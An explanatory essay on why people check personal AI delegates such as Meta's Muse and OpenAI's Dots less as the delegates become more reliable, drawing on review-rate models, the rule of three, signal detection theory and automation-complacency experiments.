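# Why people check an AI delegate less as it becomes more reliable

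## Personal delegates and what it means to review them

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that buys, schedules, replies or otherwise acts for one person, based on a prediction of what that person wants. Such systems reached a broad public in 2026. A delegate saves its user work only if the user doesn't have to recheck everything it does. This leads to a problem that psychologists and engineers have studied in cockpits and control rooms for about forty years. When a machine is nearly always right, the people responsible for it tend to check it less and miss the few mistakes it still makes.

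Suppose a woman leaves three chores to her delegate. It repeats last week's grocery order, moves a Thursday meeting to Friday at eight because a colleague asked for another time, and accepts a friend's dinner invitation in her name. These are all sensible guesses, but they are wrong because last week's order included food for a party, she takes her son to school on Fridays, and she had been hoping to get out of the dinner.

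She could catch these mistakes at three points. With approval beforehand, the delegate shows her the basket, the new time or the draft reply and waits for a yes, so she can refuse. With interruption during the work, she watches the delegate and can stop it when the party food goes into the basket. With inspection afterwards, she can go through her orders, calendar and sent messages and repair what she still can. Inspection works better for a basket than for a message her friend has already read.

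A *review* is any look of this kind, before or after the action takes effect, that could lead to a correction. Tapping "approve" without reading is not a review, because it could not lead to a correction.

### Muse and Dots in late 2026

Two products have done the most to bring delegates to ordinary users. Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026, first for the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, which are built into ChatGPT. At first, personal accounts needed the $100 Pro plan to use them. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

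According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, send email, book travel and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also stores details the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's diet, and acts on them. OpenAI's dots browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. The chores described in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include noticing that a recently bought television now costs $300 less and starting a refund request, and rearranging shifts when a volunteer event has a scheduling conflict. The Week's *Muse* (2026), a round-up of reviews, quotes Eli Tan of *The New York Times*, who had Muse order his groceries, set his fantasy football line-ups and wait on hold with his dental insurer.

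Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch, according to Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but Dots come only with paid plans and with workplace or school accounts, so the number of Dots users must be much lower.

Both products ask the user before they spend money. By default, Muse checks with the user before what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program named Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, and it allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or passes it to the user. Dots makes purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI introduced in November for Pro subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports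 that the service is now open to American Plus subscribers too. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user looks over the items, sees the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan shows that the cardholder was present, but not that they read the list of items.

Meta's examples of sensitive actions don't include moving a meeting. Axios reports that Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorized them, so a user who has authorized calendar changes might never see a prompt about the school run.

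The other two points of review, during the task and afterwards, exist in both products, but the user has to initiate them. Muse's browser is visible, and Tan watched it click through websites in a small window. A user can pause a dot at any time and change its direction, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. But both products appeal to users because they keep working while the user does something else, and someone who has closed the app will not interrupt anything. For inspection afterwards, Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) shows a similar "Recent Activity" screen, but users don't have to open either one.

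Approval beforehand is therefore the only point at which the software itself involves the user, and the makers have reasons to ask for it sparingly. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can end up approving by reflex, which undermines safety. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite earlier research in which users overwhelmed by prompts granted too much. They also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, before Muse and Dots existed. The products tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see into or control. They found no way to grant approval in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and no way to set any permissions for the remote browser that its agent mode uses.

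Muse and Dots aim for something in between, and the user can shift the balance. Muse's permissions can cover a single transaction, a service or a period of time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" for Dots and a separate check before they act. A setting that lets an agent act without asking each time is called *auto-approve*. Siegler, a technology investor and blogger, writes that many early adopters already let their agents do certain tasks automatically, though he gives no figures. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time.

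How often a user reviews a delegate's work is partly the developer's choice. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to act without user involvement, and treats this as separate from the agent's capability. A developer could therefore build a very capable delegate that asks the user about everything, or a poor one that never asks.

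### The user as the standard of correctness

A personal delegate is right when it does what its user would have chosen, and wrong when the user, fully informed, would reject what it did. The same act can therefore be right for one person and wrong for another, whereas an autopilot's altitude can be checked against an altimeter no matter who is flying. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveler who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants to share passport details.

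An outside checker can therefore catch only some of a delegate's mistakes. A program such as Sentinel can stop much *overreach*, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for, by comparing each action with the permissions the user has given. It would not catch the dinner reply in the example, because the woman had let her delegate answer friends and the polite reply broke no rule. A second AI model could guess that she would rather stay at home, but that would be another prediction of the kind that just failed, and only she can confirm whether it is right.

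Common tests have the same limit. OpenAI tracks its agents' performance with an evaluation called LifeVal. Forlini reports that it covers jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A good score is evidence that a model can do such jobs, but it doesn't measure how often the delegate will buy what a particular user wanted.

The words "fully informed" are needed because people are often content with a mistake they do not know about. If the delegate buys the more expensive of two identical coffees, the user may drink it happily for months. A *silent error* is a wrong action that produces no failure signal and looks like a correct one. Delegates seem especially prone to silent errors because the groceries still arrive, the colleague still confirms the new time, and the friend is still delighted. If the user has no preference between the options, any choice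 the delegate makes counts as correct.

### Measuring review

Four quantities describe how a delegate and its user do together.

- The **error rate**, *e*, is the share of the delegate's actions that the user would reject if fully informed.
- The **review rate**, *r*, is the share of actions that the user reviews.
- The **detection chance**, *d*, is the chance that a user who reviews a wrong action notices that it is wrong.
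- The **catch rate** is the share of errors that review stops. It equals *r* × *d* as long as reviews do not target likely errors.

*Uncaught errors* are the errors that pass review, as a share of all actions: *e*(1 − *rd*).

Suppose a delegate carries out 1,000 actions and gets 100 of them wrong, so its error rate, *e*, is 10%. Its user reviews 80% of the actions and notices 75% of the errors she looks at. Her catch rate is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. She stops 60 errors, and 40 go through, which is 4% of all actions.

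The condition about targeting matters in practice because a user who can sense when her delegate is likely to be wrong, and checks more carefully then, will catch more than *rd*. The approval prompts in Muse and Dots don't quite target errors this way, since they flag costly or sensitive actions, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong.

*Review decay* is a fall over time in how often or how carefully a user reviews a delegate. *r* can fall when the user switches on auto-approve or stops opening the activity log, and *d* can fall when she still opens every prompt but only glances at it. A company's records would easily show the change of setting but would hardly show that she was only glancing at the prompts.

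### Why reliable machines worry psychologists

The worry goes back to "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, yet leave them the tasks that could not be automated, mainly checking that the machine works properly and taking over when it does not. People do both badly. Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators also monitor a machine poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time, and the skills they need to take over fade with disuse. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

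Part of this doesn't apply well to delegates. Reviewing Muse's work takes seconds, and hours may pass before the next review, so nobody sits watching it for a four-hour shift. Her remark about machines that have run well for a long time applies much better. Later research has identified several separate effects within the old worry, and people often confuse them.

*Complacency* means monitoring automation less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. A user who stops reviewing small orders placed by a delegate that almost never errs may be sensible, because the time spent checking can be worth more than the loss it prevents.

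The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency of people to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch without a break. The decline usually appears within the first half hour, and a break helps.

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for or weighing other evidence. A user shows this bias if she has her own calendar open but still accepts the delegate's report that Friday is free without checking. She could do this on her first day using the delegate.

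The *low-prevalence effect* is the finding that people searching for targets miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare. It can affect even a user who opens every prompt, in which case *d* falls while *r* stays the same.

Of these, only the vigilance decrement depends on watching for a long time. Complacency and the low-prevalence effect depend on expecting few errors, which a good delegate leads people to do. Automation bias requires neither, though a good record presumably strengthens it.

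### Two forms of the reliability paradox

The *reliability paradox* is the claim that people check automation less when it is more reliable. The name is also used for two different claims about errors. One is that the catch rate, the share of errors that review stops, falls as the delegate improves. The other is that a better delegate leaves the user with more uncaught errors in total. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

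Suppose, using invented figures, that the delegate improves and the user responds by reviewing only 20% of its actions, while the chance of detection stays at 75%.

| Per 1,000 actions | Errors | Catch rate | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original delegate, 80% reviewed | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Somewhat better delegate, 20% reviewed | 60 | 15% | 9 | 51 |
| Much better delegate, 20% reviewed | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |

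The catch rate falls sharply in both of the lower rows, but more errors get through only with the somewhat better delegate. With the much better one, the user is just as careless, yet fewer errors get through than at the start. This count treats a wrong yogurt and a wrong flight as one error each. It is also per action, so a user who delegates ten times as many chores may face more uncaught errors even if a smaller share of actions end in one.

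The stronger claim, that uncaught errors rise as the delegate improves, can hold only if the new error rate is above the old rate of uncaught errors, because uncaught errors cannot exceed total errors. In the example, that old rate is 4%, so a delegate whose error rate falls from 10% to 3% cannot leave its user with a higher rate of uncaught errors, even if she stops reviewing its work. The fewer errors a user was catching before, the smaller the improvement needed to rule out such a rise. If the woman had caught only one error in ten, a drop in the error rate from 10% to 9% would have been enough.

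## Why checking falls as errors become rare

The simplest reason to check a better delegate less is that checking stops being worth the time. A review costs the user something every time, but it saves her something only when the action was wrong and she notices. Let *c* be the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. On average a review then saves *e* × *d* × *L*, and it pays for itself when

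*e* · *d* · *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *d* · *L* gives the error rate at which a review breaks even, *c* / (*d* · *L*). If all actions look alike to a user who wants to keep her costs down, she should review every action when the error rate is above this threshold and none when it is below.

### A small improvement and a jump in uncaught errors

Suppose a review takes half a minute, which is worth $0.25 to a user who values her time at $30 an hour. She catches 80% of the errors she reviews, and each error that gets through costs her $20. Reviewing is worth her time only if the delegate's error rate is above 0.25 / (0.8 × 20), about 1.56%, or one error in 64 actions. If the rate is just above that threshold, a very small improvement in the delegate can make reviewing no longer worthwhile.

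| Error rate | Her policy | Uncaught errors | Reviewing, per action | Losses, per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Review everything | 0.32% | $0.25 | $0.064 | $0.314 |
| 1.5% | Review nothing | 1.5% | $0 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

The delegate got slightly better, and uncaught errors rose almost fivefold. So the stronger form of the reliability paradox can occur even for a user who reasons correctly. She is also slightly better off, because she saved 25 cents of reviewing and took on 23.6 cents of extra losses. In this model an improvement can never raise her total cost, because she could keep reviewing exactly as before and lose less when the delegate errs less.

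That argument holds only if she bears the losses herself. If the delegate moves a meeting to a bad time, her colleague also loses part of a morning, and she may not count that loss in *L*. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model of workers who use AI advice depends on a similar split, in which the worker makes the effort to check but the employer wants the result.

The jump is also likely to be sharper than a real user would produce. Some reviews take longer than others and some actions matter more, so people would probably cut back gradually. Suppose a user catches 60% of errors when the error rate is 10%, and reduces her reviews in proportion as errors become rarer. Her catch rate is then 6*e*, where *e* is the error rate, and uncaught errors make up *e*(1 − 6*e*) of all actions. As the error rate falls, that share rises from 4% to a peak of about 4.2% at an error rate of 8.3%, then drops to 3.5% at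 an error rate of 5%. With this kind of response, uncaught errors rise only while she still catches more than half of all errors. Whether the stronger claim holds depends a good deal on how abruptly people stop checking.

The formula predicts that people will check more when checking takes less effort or errors have worse consequences, and some evidence supports this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of an error were more salient. It also reports that nearly all such evidence predates agents that carry out long tasks, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions apply to autonomous actions. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, users said they adjusted their oversight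 to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Their accounts are close to the formula, although people can also describe a habit as a decision after the fact.

Quicker reviews don't necessarily help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise result can hide where in a long task the decisive action happened. A user who reads only the summary spends less on each review but also notices less. If a glance costs five cents and reveals 16% of errors, the cost and the detection chance both fall to a fifth of what they were, so the threshold stays at 1.56%.

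### When one error in a hundred costs $2,000

Most of a delegate's errors presumably cost little, but a few will cost much more. One error in a hundred might cost $2,000, for example, because the delegate booked a nonrefundable trip for the wrong week. With the other figures unchanged, the mean loss per error rises to 0.99 × $20 + 0.01 × $2,000, or $39.80, and the threshold falls to about 0.79%.

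A user who has seen only errors that cost $20 each will still set her threshold for reviewing at an error rate of 1.56%, so she will stop reviewing too early. At an error rate of 1.5%, she reviews nothing and thinks the delegate's errors cost her $0.30 per action, when they actually cost about $0.60. Reviewing everything would have reduced her total cost to $0.37 per action.

She will be slow to learn otherwise from experience. At that error rate, the delegate makes a $2,000 mistake about once in 6,700 actions, so someone who delegates 50 chores a week would wait an average of two and a half years for the first one. Even after a hundred errors, there is a 37% chance that none of them cost $2,000.

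She can do much better if she sorts actions by how much an error would cost. Suppose that all the expensive errors come from travel bookings, which make up one action in a hundred, and that the delegate gets 1% of actions wrong in both bookings and everything else. The threshold for bookings is 0.25 / (0.8 × 2,000), or one error in 6,400, which is far below 1%, so she should review them. The threshold for everything else is still 1.56%, which is above 1%, so she should leave the rest unchecked.

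| Per 1,000 actions, error rate 1% | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors uncaught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | $398 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | $330 |
| Review only travel bookings | 10 | 0.08 | 9.92 | $241 |

Choosing what to review by its stakes costs the least, but it catches fewer than one error in a hundred. A researcher who measured only this user's catch rate would conclude that she had nearly stopped checking.

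Several recent papers on agents give similar advice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and on actions that affect people other than the one who delegated. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a cost formula in which a decision sent to a human costs more than one the agent takes alone, and each autonomous error carries a penalty. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. Its model counts only time as a cost, and the paper proposes future work on mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

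The prompts that Muse and Dots show before a purchase roughly follow this advice. But the stakes are easy to judge from a price and much harder to judge from a message. A two-line reply to a friend is free to send and could do more damage than booking the wrong flight.

### What a clean record shows

So far we have assumed that the user knows her delegate's error rate. In reality she has to infer it, and usually her only evidence is that nothing seems to have gone wrong.

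If a delegate errs at a rate *e*, and each action is independent of the others, the chance of *n* faultless actions in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* faultless actions, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations, and credited it to Hanley's 1983 paper, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

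Fifty faultless actions only put the upper bound on the delegate's error rate at about 6%. A delegate that gets 2% of its actions wrong has a 36% chance of completing fifty without a mistake. To bring the bound below the 1.56% threshold, the user would need 192 faultless actions. She would need 19,200 for the travel bookings, which have a far lower threshold, so a clean record by itself will never justify letting those bookings through unchecked.

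These figures assume that she would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants, advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. A user who notices 80% of the errors in the actions she reviews needs 240 reviews without finding an error to reach the same bound, and actions she never looked at provide almost no evidence. The record also has to cover the same kind of chore. A year of correct grocery orders is little evidence that the delegate will book flights correctly, and the developer may replace the underlying model in the meantime.

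The upper bound is close to a worst case, so a user should not treat it as the delegate's likely error rate. To decide whether to review, she needs something more like an average over the rates she considers plausible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using upper bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and that people do better to start from what they already know and update it. The same paper warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, as they do here. Under two textbook choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, the user's average estimate reaches the threshold after 62 and 31 faultless actions respectively. Figures on how often the delegate errs for people with similar habits would be a better starting point than either prior.

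### How unseen errors make a delegate look better

A second problem is that the user's evidence depends on how much she checks. An error she doesn't catch may still come to light by itself, as when the wrong groceries arrive and she notices. If *s* is the share of uncaught errors that surface on their own, then the error rate she experiences is

*e* × [*rd* + *s*(1 − *rd*)]

Suppose a delegate makes errors in 2% of its actions, a user catches 80% of the errors in the actions she reviews, and one in ten of the errors she doesn't catch surfaces later. If she reviews every action, she learns of errors in 1.64% of them. If she reviews only a tenth, she learns of errors in 0.34% of all actions. The delegate then seems almost five times as reliable, even though its error rate is still 2%.

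This can turn a brief lapse into a lasting one. In the $20 example the threshold was 1.56%, so a delegate with a 2% error rate is worth reviewing, and the experienced rate of 1.64% is also above the threshold. But if she skips more than about one review in twenty, the experienced rate falls below it. After a busy month in which she reviews half of the actions, the delegate appears to err only 0.92% of the time, so she concludes that she was being overcautious and stops reviewing. Her uncaught errors then rise from 0.4% of actions to 2%, although the delegate is no better than before. In this case she is worse off, because her cost per action rises from $0.33 to $0.40.

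*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who, at each step, solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer and verify it, depending on how reliable they believe the AI is. Users find out for certain whether an answer was correct only by verifying it. Using an answer without verifying it gives them a noisier signal, which tends to make the AI look more reliable than it is. Collective overreliance in this model means that the population stops verifying answers and accepts them instead.

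The user can correct for this by dividing the errors she caught by the number of actions she reviewed. The result is 1.6% whether she reviews every action or a random tenth of them. But people probably don't keep such a tally. They are more likely to remember how often they have noticed errors lately, and that number falls when they stop checking.

Relatedly, the threshold formula counts only the error a review might stop, but the user also learns from a review whether her estimate of the delegate is still right. *When Should Users Check?* says of its own model that as true error rates drop, checking becomes less a way of catching frequent errors and more a way of keeping trust calibrated. A few random reviews can be worth doing even when each one alone takes more effort than it saves.

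### Attention that drifts elsewhere

Psychologists explain the decline without assuming that people calculate whether checking is worth the effort. In the best-known account, "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A person with several things to do shifts attention from a machine that seems to be working well to the tasks that won't get done otherwise. How much attention shifts depends on the machine's reliability, the person and the workload.

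The model also includes a feedback loop. Because the machine is usually right, paying less attention to it usually has no bad consequences, so the person learns that less checking is safe and pays even less attention. A noticeable failure leads the person to check more. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Other tasks are very likely to compete for attention when people use a delegate, since they use it in order to do something else.

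Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two to four readings while keeping up with other tasks. The results suggested that people follow a wrong diagnosis because they don't finish checking, discount information that contradicts it, or look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. For a personal delegate, an unfinished check could mean a lower review rate, and the other two failures would lower the chance of detecting an error.

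In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues summarize, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a false diagnosis, and most of them had not checked all the necessary readings. This tendency was stronger among participants who had never experienced a failure of the aid. The 2012 experiments likewise found that failures had stronger effects than good experience did. One failure that people notice should therefore reverse much of the decline in checking, but an error they don't notice will not.

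The economic and attentional accounts agree that a better record leads to less checking, but differ on whether the user is aware of the change. If she is weighing whether checking is worth the effort, she should be able to say why she stopped, and should start again when the stakes rise. If her attention has drifted, she may not notice until something goes wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews that fit both accounts. Some participants described choosing to engage less with tasks that didn't deserve more effort. Another recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Both processes probably operate in the same person.

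### Why a careful reviewer still misses rare errors

Signal detection theory, a mathematical theory of decisions made on ambiguous evidence, offers an explanation of why even someone who opens every prompt should get worse at spotting errors. Neither of the previous accounts explains this.

Suppose every action the delegate proposes looks more or less odd to the user. Wrong actions look odder than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. A correct order may contain an unfamiliar brand, and a wrong meeting time may look normal. The user stops any action that looks odder than some cutoff, called the *criterion*. Her *sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups lie, and it limits how well she can do overall. The criterion determines how her mistakes divide between misses (wrong actions she lets through) and false alarms (correct actions she stops).

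*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula for the best criterion. Applied to a delegate, the user should stop an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a right one, where

β = [(1 − *e*) / *e*] × [cost of a false alarm / loss that a catch avoids]

As errors become rare, the first bracket grows, so she should require stronger evidence before stopping anything. To see how much this matters, suppose a false alarm costs $2 and her sensitivity is fixed, with two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart.

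| Error rate | Loss from an error | β | Wrong actions she stops | Right actions she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | 0.9 | 85% | 17% |
| 1% | $20 | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | $2,000 | 0.1 | 98% | 56% |

Her eyesight and judgment are the same in every row. Her detection chance falls by almost half between the top two rows only because she is right to be less suspicious. If she reviews every action, uncaught errors still fall from 1.5% to 0.56% of actions, so this effect supports the claim about the catch rate but not the one about the total. It also means that *d* isn't really a constant. A better delegate makes each review less valuable because there are fewer errors to find and because the user is less ready to recognize one.

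Real searchers behave roughly this way. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As a share of all displays, though, misses fell from 3.5% to 0.3%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their criterion became more conservative by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

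In those experiments, the conservative shift was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. A delegate's user gets less regular feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for her. In some classification tasks without feedback, people drift the opposite way and begin to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. A user whose delegate rarely makes mistakes might similarly begin to count borderline restaurant choices as errors. In visual search, however, withholding feedback has mostly weakened or removed the shift without reversing it.

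A change of criterion probably doesn't fully explain the misses either. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in one display in ten. Adding extra displays that contained a T, with feedback afterward, helped people find the rare real ones, and false alarms hardly changed. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the extra trials drew people's attention toward features of the target they had been seeing often. That experiment showed no change of criterion and no increase in the number of items inspected. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. This limits how much planted errors could help people check a delegate, whose mistakes can take almost any form.

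According to the formula, high stakes should compensate for rarity. In the bottom row of the table, the ideal user catches 98% of the $2,000 errors but also stops more than half of the good actions for a second look. People don't adjust nearly so well. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, note that people do not easily adapt their criterion to objective payoffs. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others did help people find rare ones, but when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. So a user who sensibly saves her reviews for expensive actions may still review them with the leniency she learned from hundreds of cheap ones.

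### When less checking counts as complacency

Experimenters had typically inferred "complacency" from the fact that people missed a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000, and Moray returned to the subject in 2003. Someone who has to watch several things at once will miss some failures, however well she divides her attention. Moray and Inagaki argued that a person is complacent only if she checks the machine less often than an optimal observer would. Someone who checks more often is too skeptical, and someone who checks at the optimal rate is not at fault for the failures she misses. They also thought the word unfairly blamed operators for behavior that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

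Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, applied this idea by calculating an optimal sampling strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. They compared it with data from earlier experiments. People who had used constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the optimal strategy, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency as the cause.

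Parasuraman and Manzey gave the usual reply, that researchers no longer have to infer poor monitoring from missed failures because they can record what people look at. In the life-support experiments, participants could verify a diagnosis only by opening certain readings, so the experimenters knew exactly who had checked too little.

The experiments answer half of the objection by measuring checking separately from its results. But they treat complete verification as the standard, and an optimal observer might reasonably skip some checks when an aid is nearly always right and other work is waiting. Calling the shortfall complacent still requires some estimate of how much effort checking takes and how much loss it prevents.

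That estimate is especially hard to make for personal delegates. A user who never reviews a delegate with a 1.5% error rate is behaving optimally if every error costs $20, but is complacent if one error in a hundred costs $2,000. The two cases can look identical in the company's logs and, for the first couple of years, to the user.

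## Laboratory studies of people monitoring machines

In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the machine fails and can count who notices, so they can measure what can't be determined from a company's logs. Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, is the classic demonstration of the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice rare signals as a watch goes on. Mackworth studied the problem after British radar operators in the Second World War began to miss submarines late in their watches. In the test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step at a time and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

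Mackworth's watchers had no machine to rely on and nothing else to do. The experiments on complacency, which began around 1990, gave people both.

### A program that watches the gauges

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people did a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a program monitored the gauges for them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the procedure in more detail for 24 adults, who were presumably among the 40.

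Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted away from the center. The program usually detected the fault, a red light came on, and the pointer returned to the center within four seconds. When the program missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key. If the participant didn't, the pointer returned by itself, apparently with no message that the fault had been missed.

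The program consistently caught 14 of every 16 faults for some participants and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. In the last 20 minutes, the program stopped working.

The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people whose program varied in reliability caught far more of the faults it missed, and after four ten-minute blocks they were catching more than 80%. The figures usually quoted from the 1993 paper are averages of 82% for this group and 33% for people whose program had constant reliability. When the program stopped working, the constant group improved but still did not reach the other group's level. Skill doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had detected faults equally well when they practiced by hand.

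### Constant reliability and high reliability

This experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, although writers often cite it as proof that people check more reliable automation less. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in monitoring between people whose constant program missed 2 of 16 faults and people whose constant program missed 7, a result they called somewhat surprising. If they divided the 24 adults evenly, only six used each constant program, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. In another 1993 study, May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied reliability and did find that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

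The researchers explained the main result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and that the view hardens if the device behaves the same way each time. She called this premature cognitive commitment. People have no chance to settle on a view of a program that performs well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten.

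This table converts the detection rates into uncaught errors. It assumes that both constant groups caught 33% and that the variable group caught 82% in both its good and bad blocks.

| Program, per 16 faults | Missed by the program | Caught by the person | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low reliability | 7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Constant, high reliability | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Variable (average) | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

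Of the two constant programs, the better one left far fewer errors uncaught, which goes against the stronger form of the reliability paradox. But it also left more errors uncaught than the variable program, which missed more than twice as many faults. So a better machine can leave more errors uncaught in total, at least in a simulator, and here it did so because it was also steadier.

Reliability and steadiness would be hard to separate in a personal delegate. A delegate that is right 99% of the time has little room to vary, so very reliable automation is nearly always steady too. The 1993 study could separate them because even its "high" reliability program missed one fault in eight.

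### The role of competing tasks

The 1993 paper also found that when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the program's failures very efficiently, whether the program's reliability was constant or variable. So the participants who missed two failures in three were able to see them but were looking at something else.

The participants also had some reason to check the gauges less. The experimenters had told them to focus on tracking and fuel because a program would do the monitoring, although they were still responsible for anything it missed. They seem to have faced no penalty for missing a fault. Moray and Inagaki objected to this sort of design because nobody had worked out how often a sensible person should look at the gauges.

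The variable group had the same instructions and the same other tasks as the constant group. It caught more than twice the share of failures, and its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. With so few participants, a small decline could have gone unnoticed, but it looks as though the constant group could have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on the other tasks.

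In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the automation's reliability and consistency. They called overreliance on automation *misuse*, as distinct from *disuse*, in which people neglect automation that would have helped them. They also noted that people differ so much that it is hard to predict what any one person will do.

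Someone who approves a delegate's grocery basket during a meeting is like the participants who had to handle the joystick and the fuel tanks while watching the gauges. Reviewing the week's orders on Sunday evening, without doing anything else, is closer to the task of the participants who watched only the gauges and missed very little.

### Failures that come only once

The "high reliability" program of 1993 let two faults through in ten minutes, too many for a delegate that is supposed to be nearly always right. In "Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure" (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested more reliable automation, which failed once in a half-hour session. Many participants who had other tasks missed that failure, and they were more likely to miss it near the end of the session than near the beginning.

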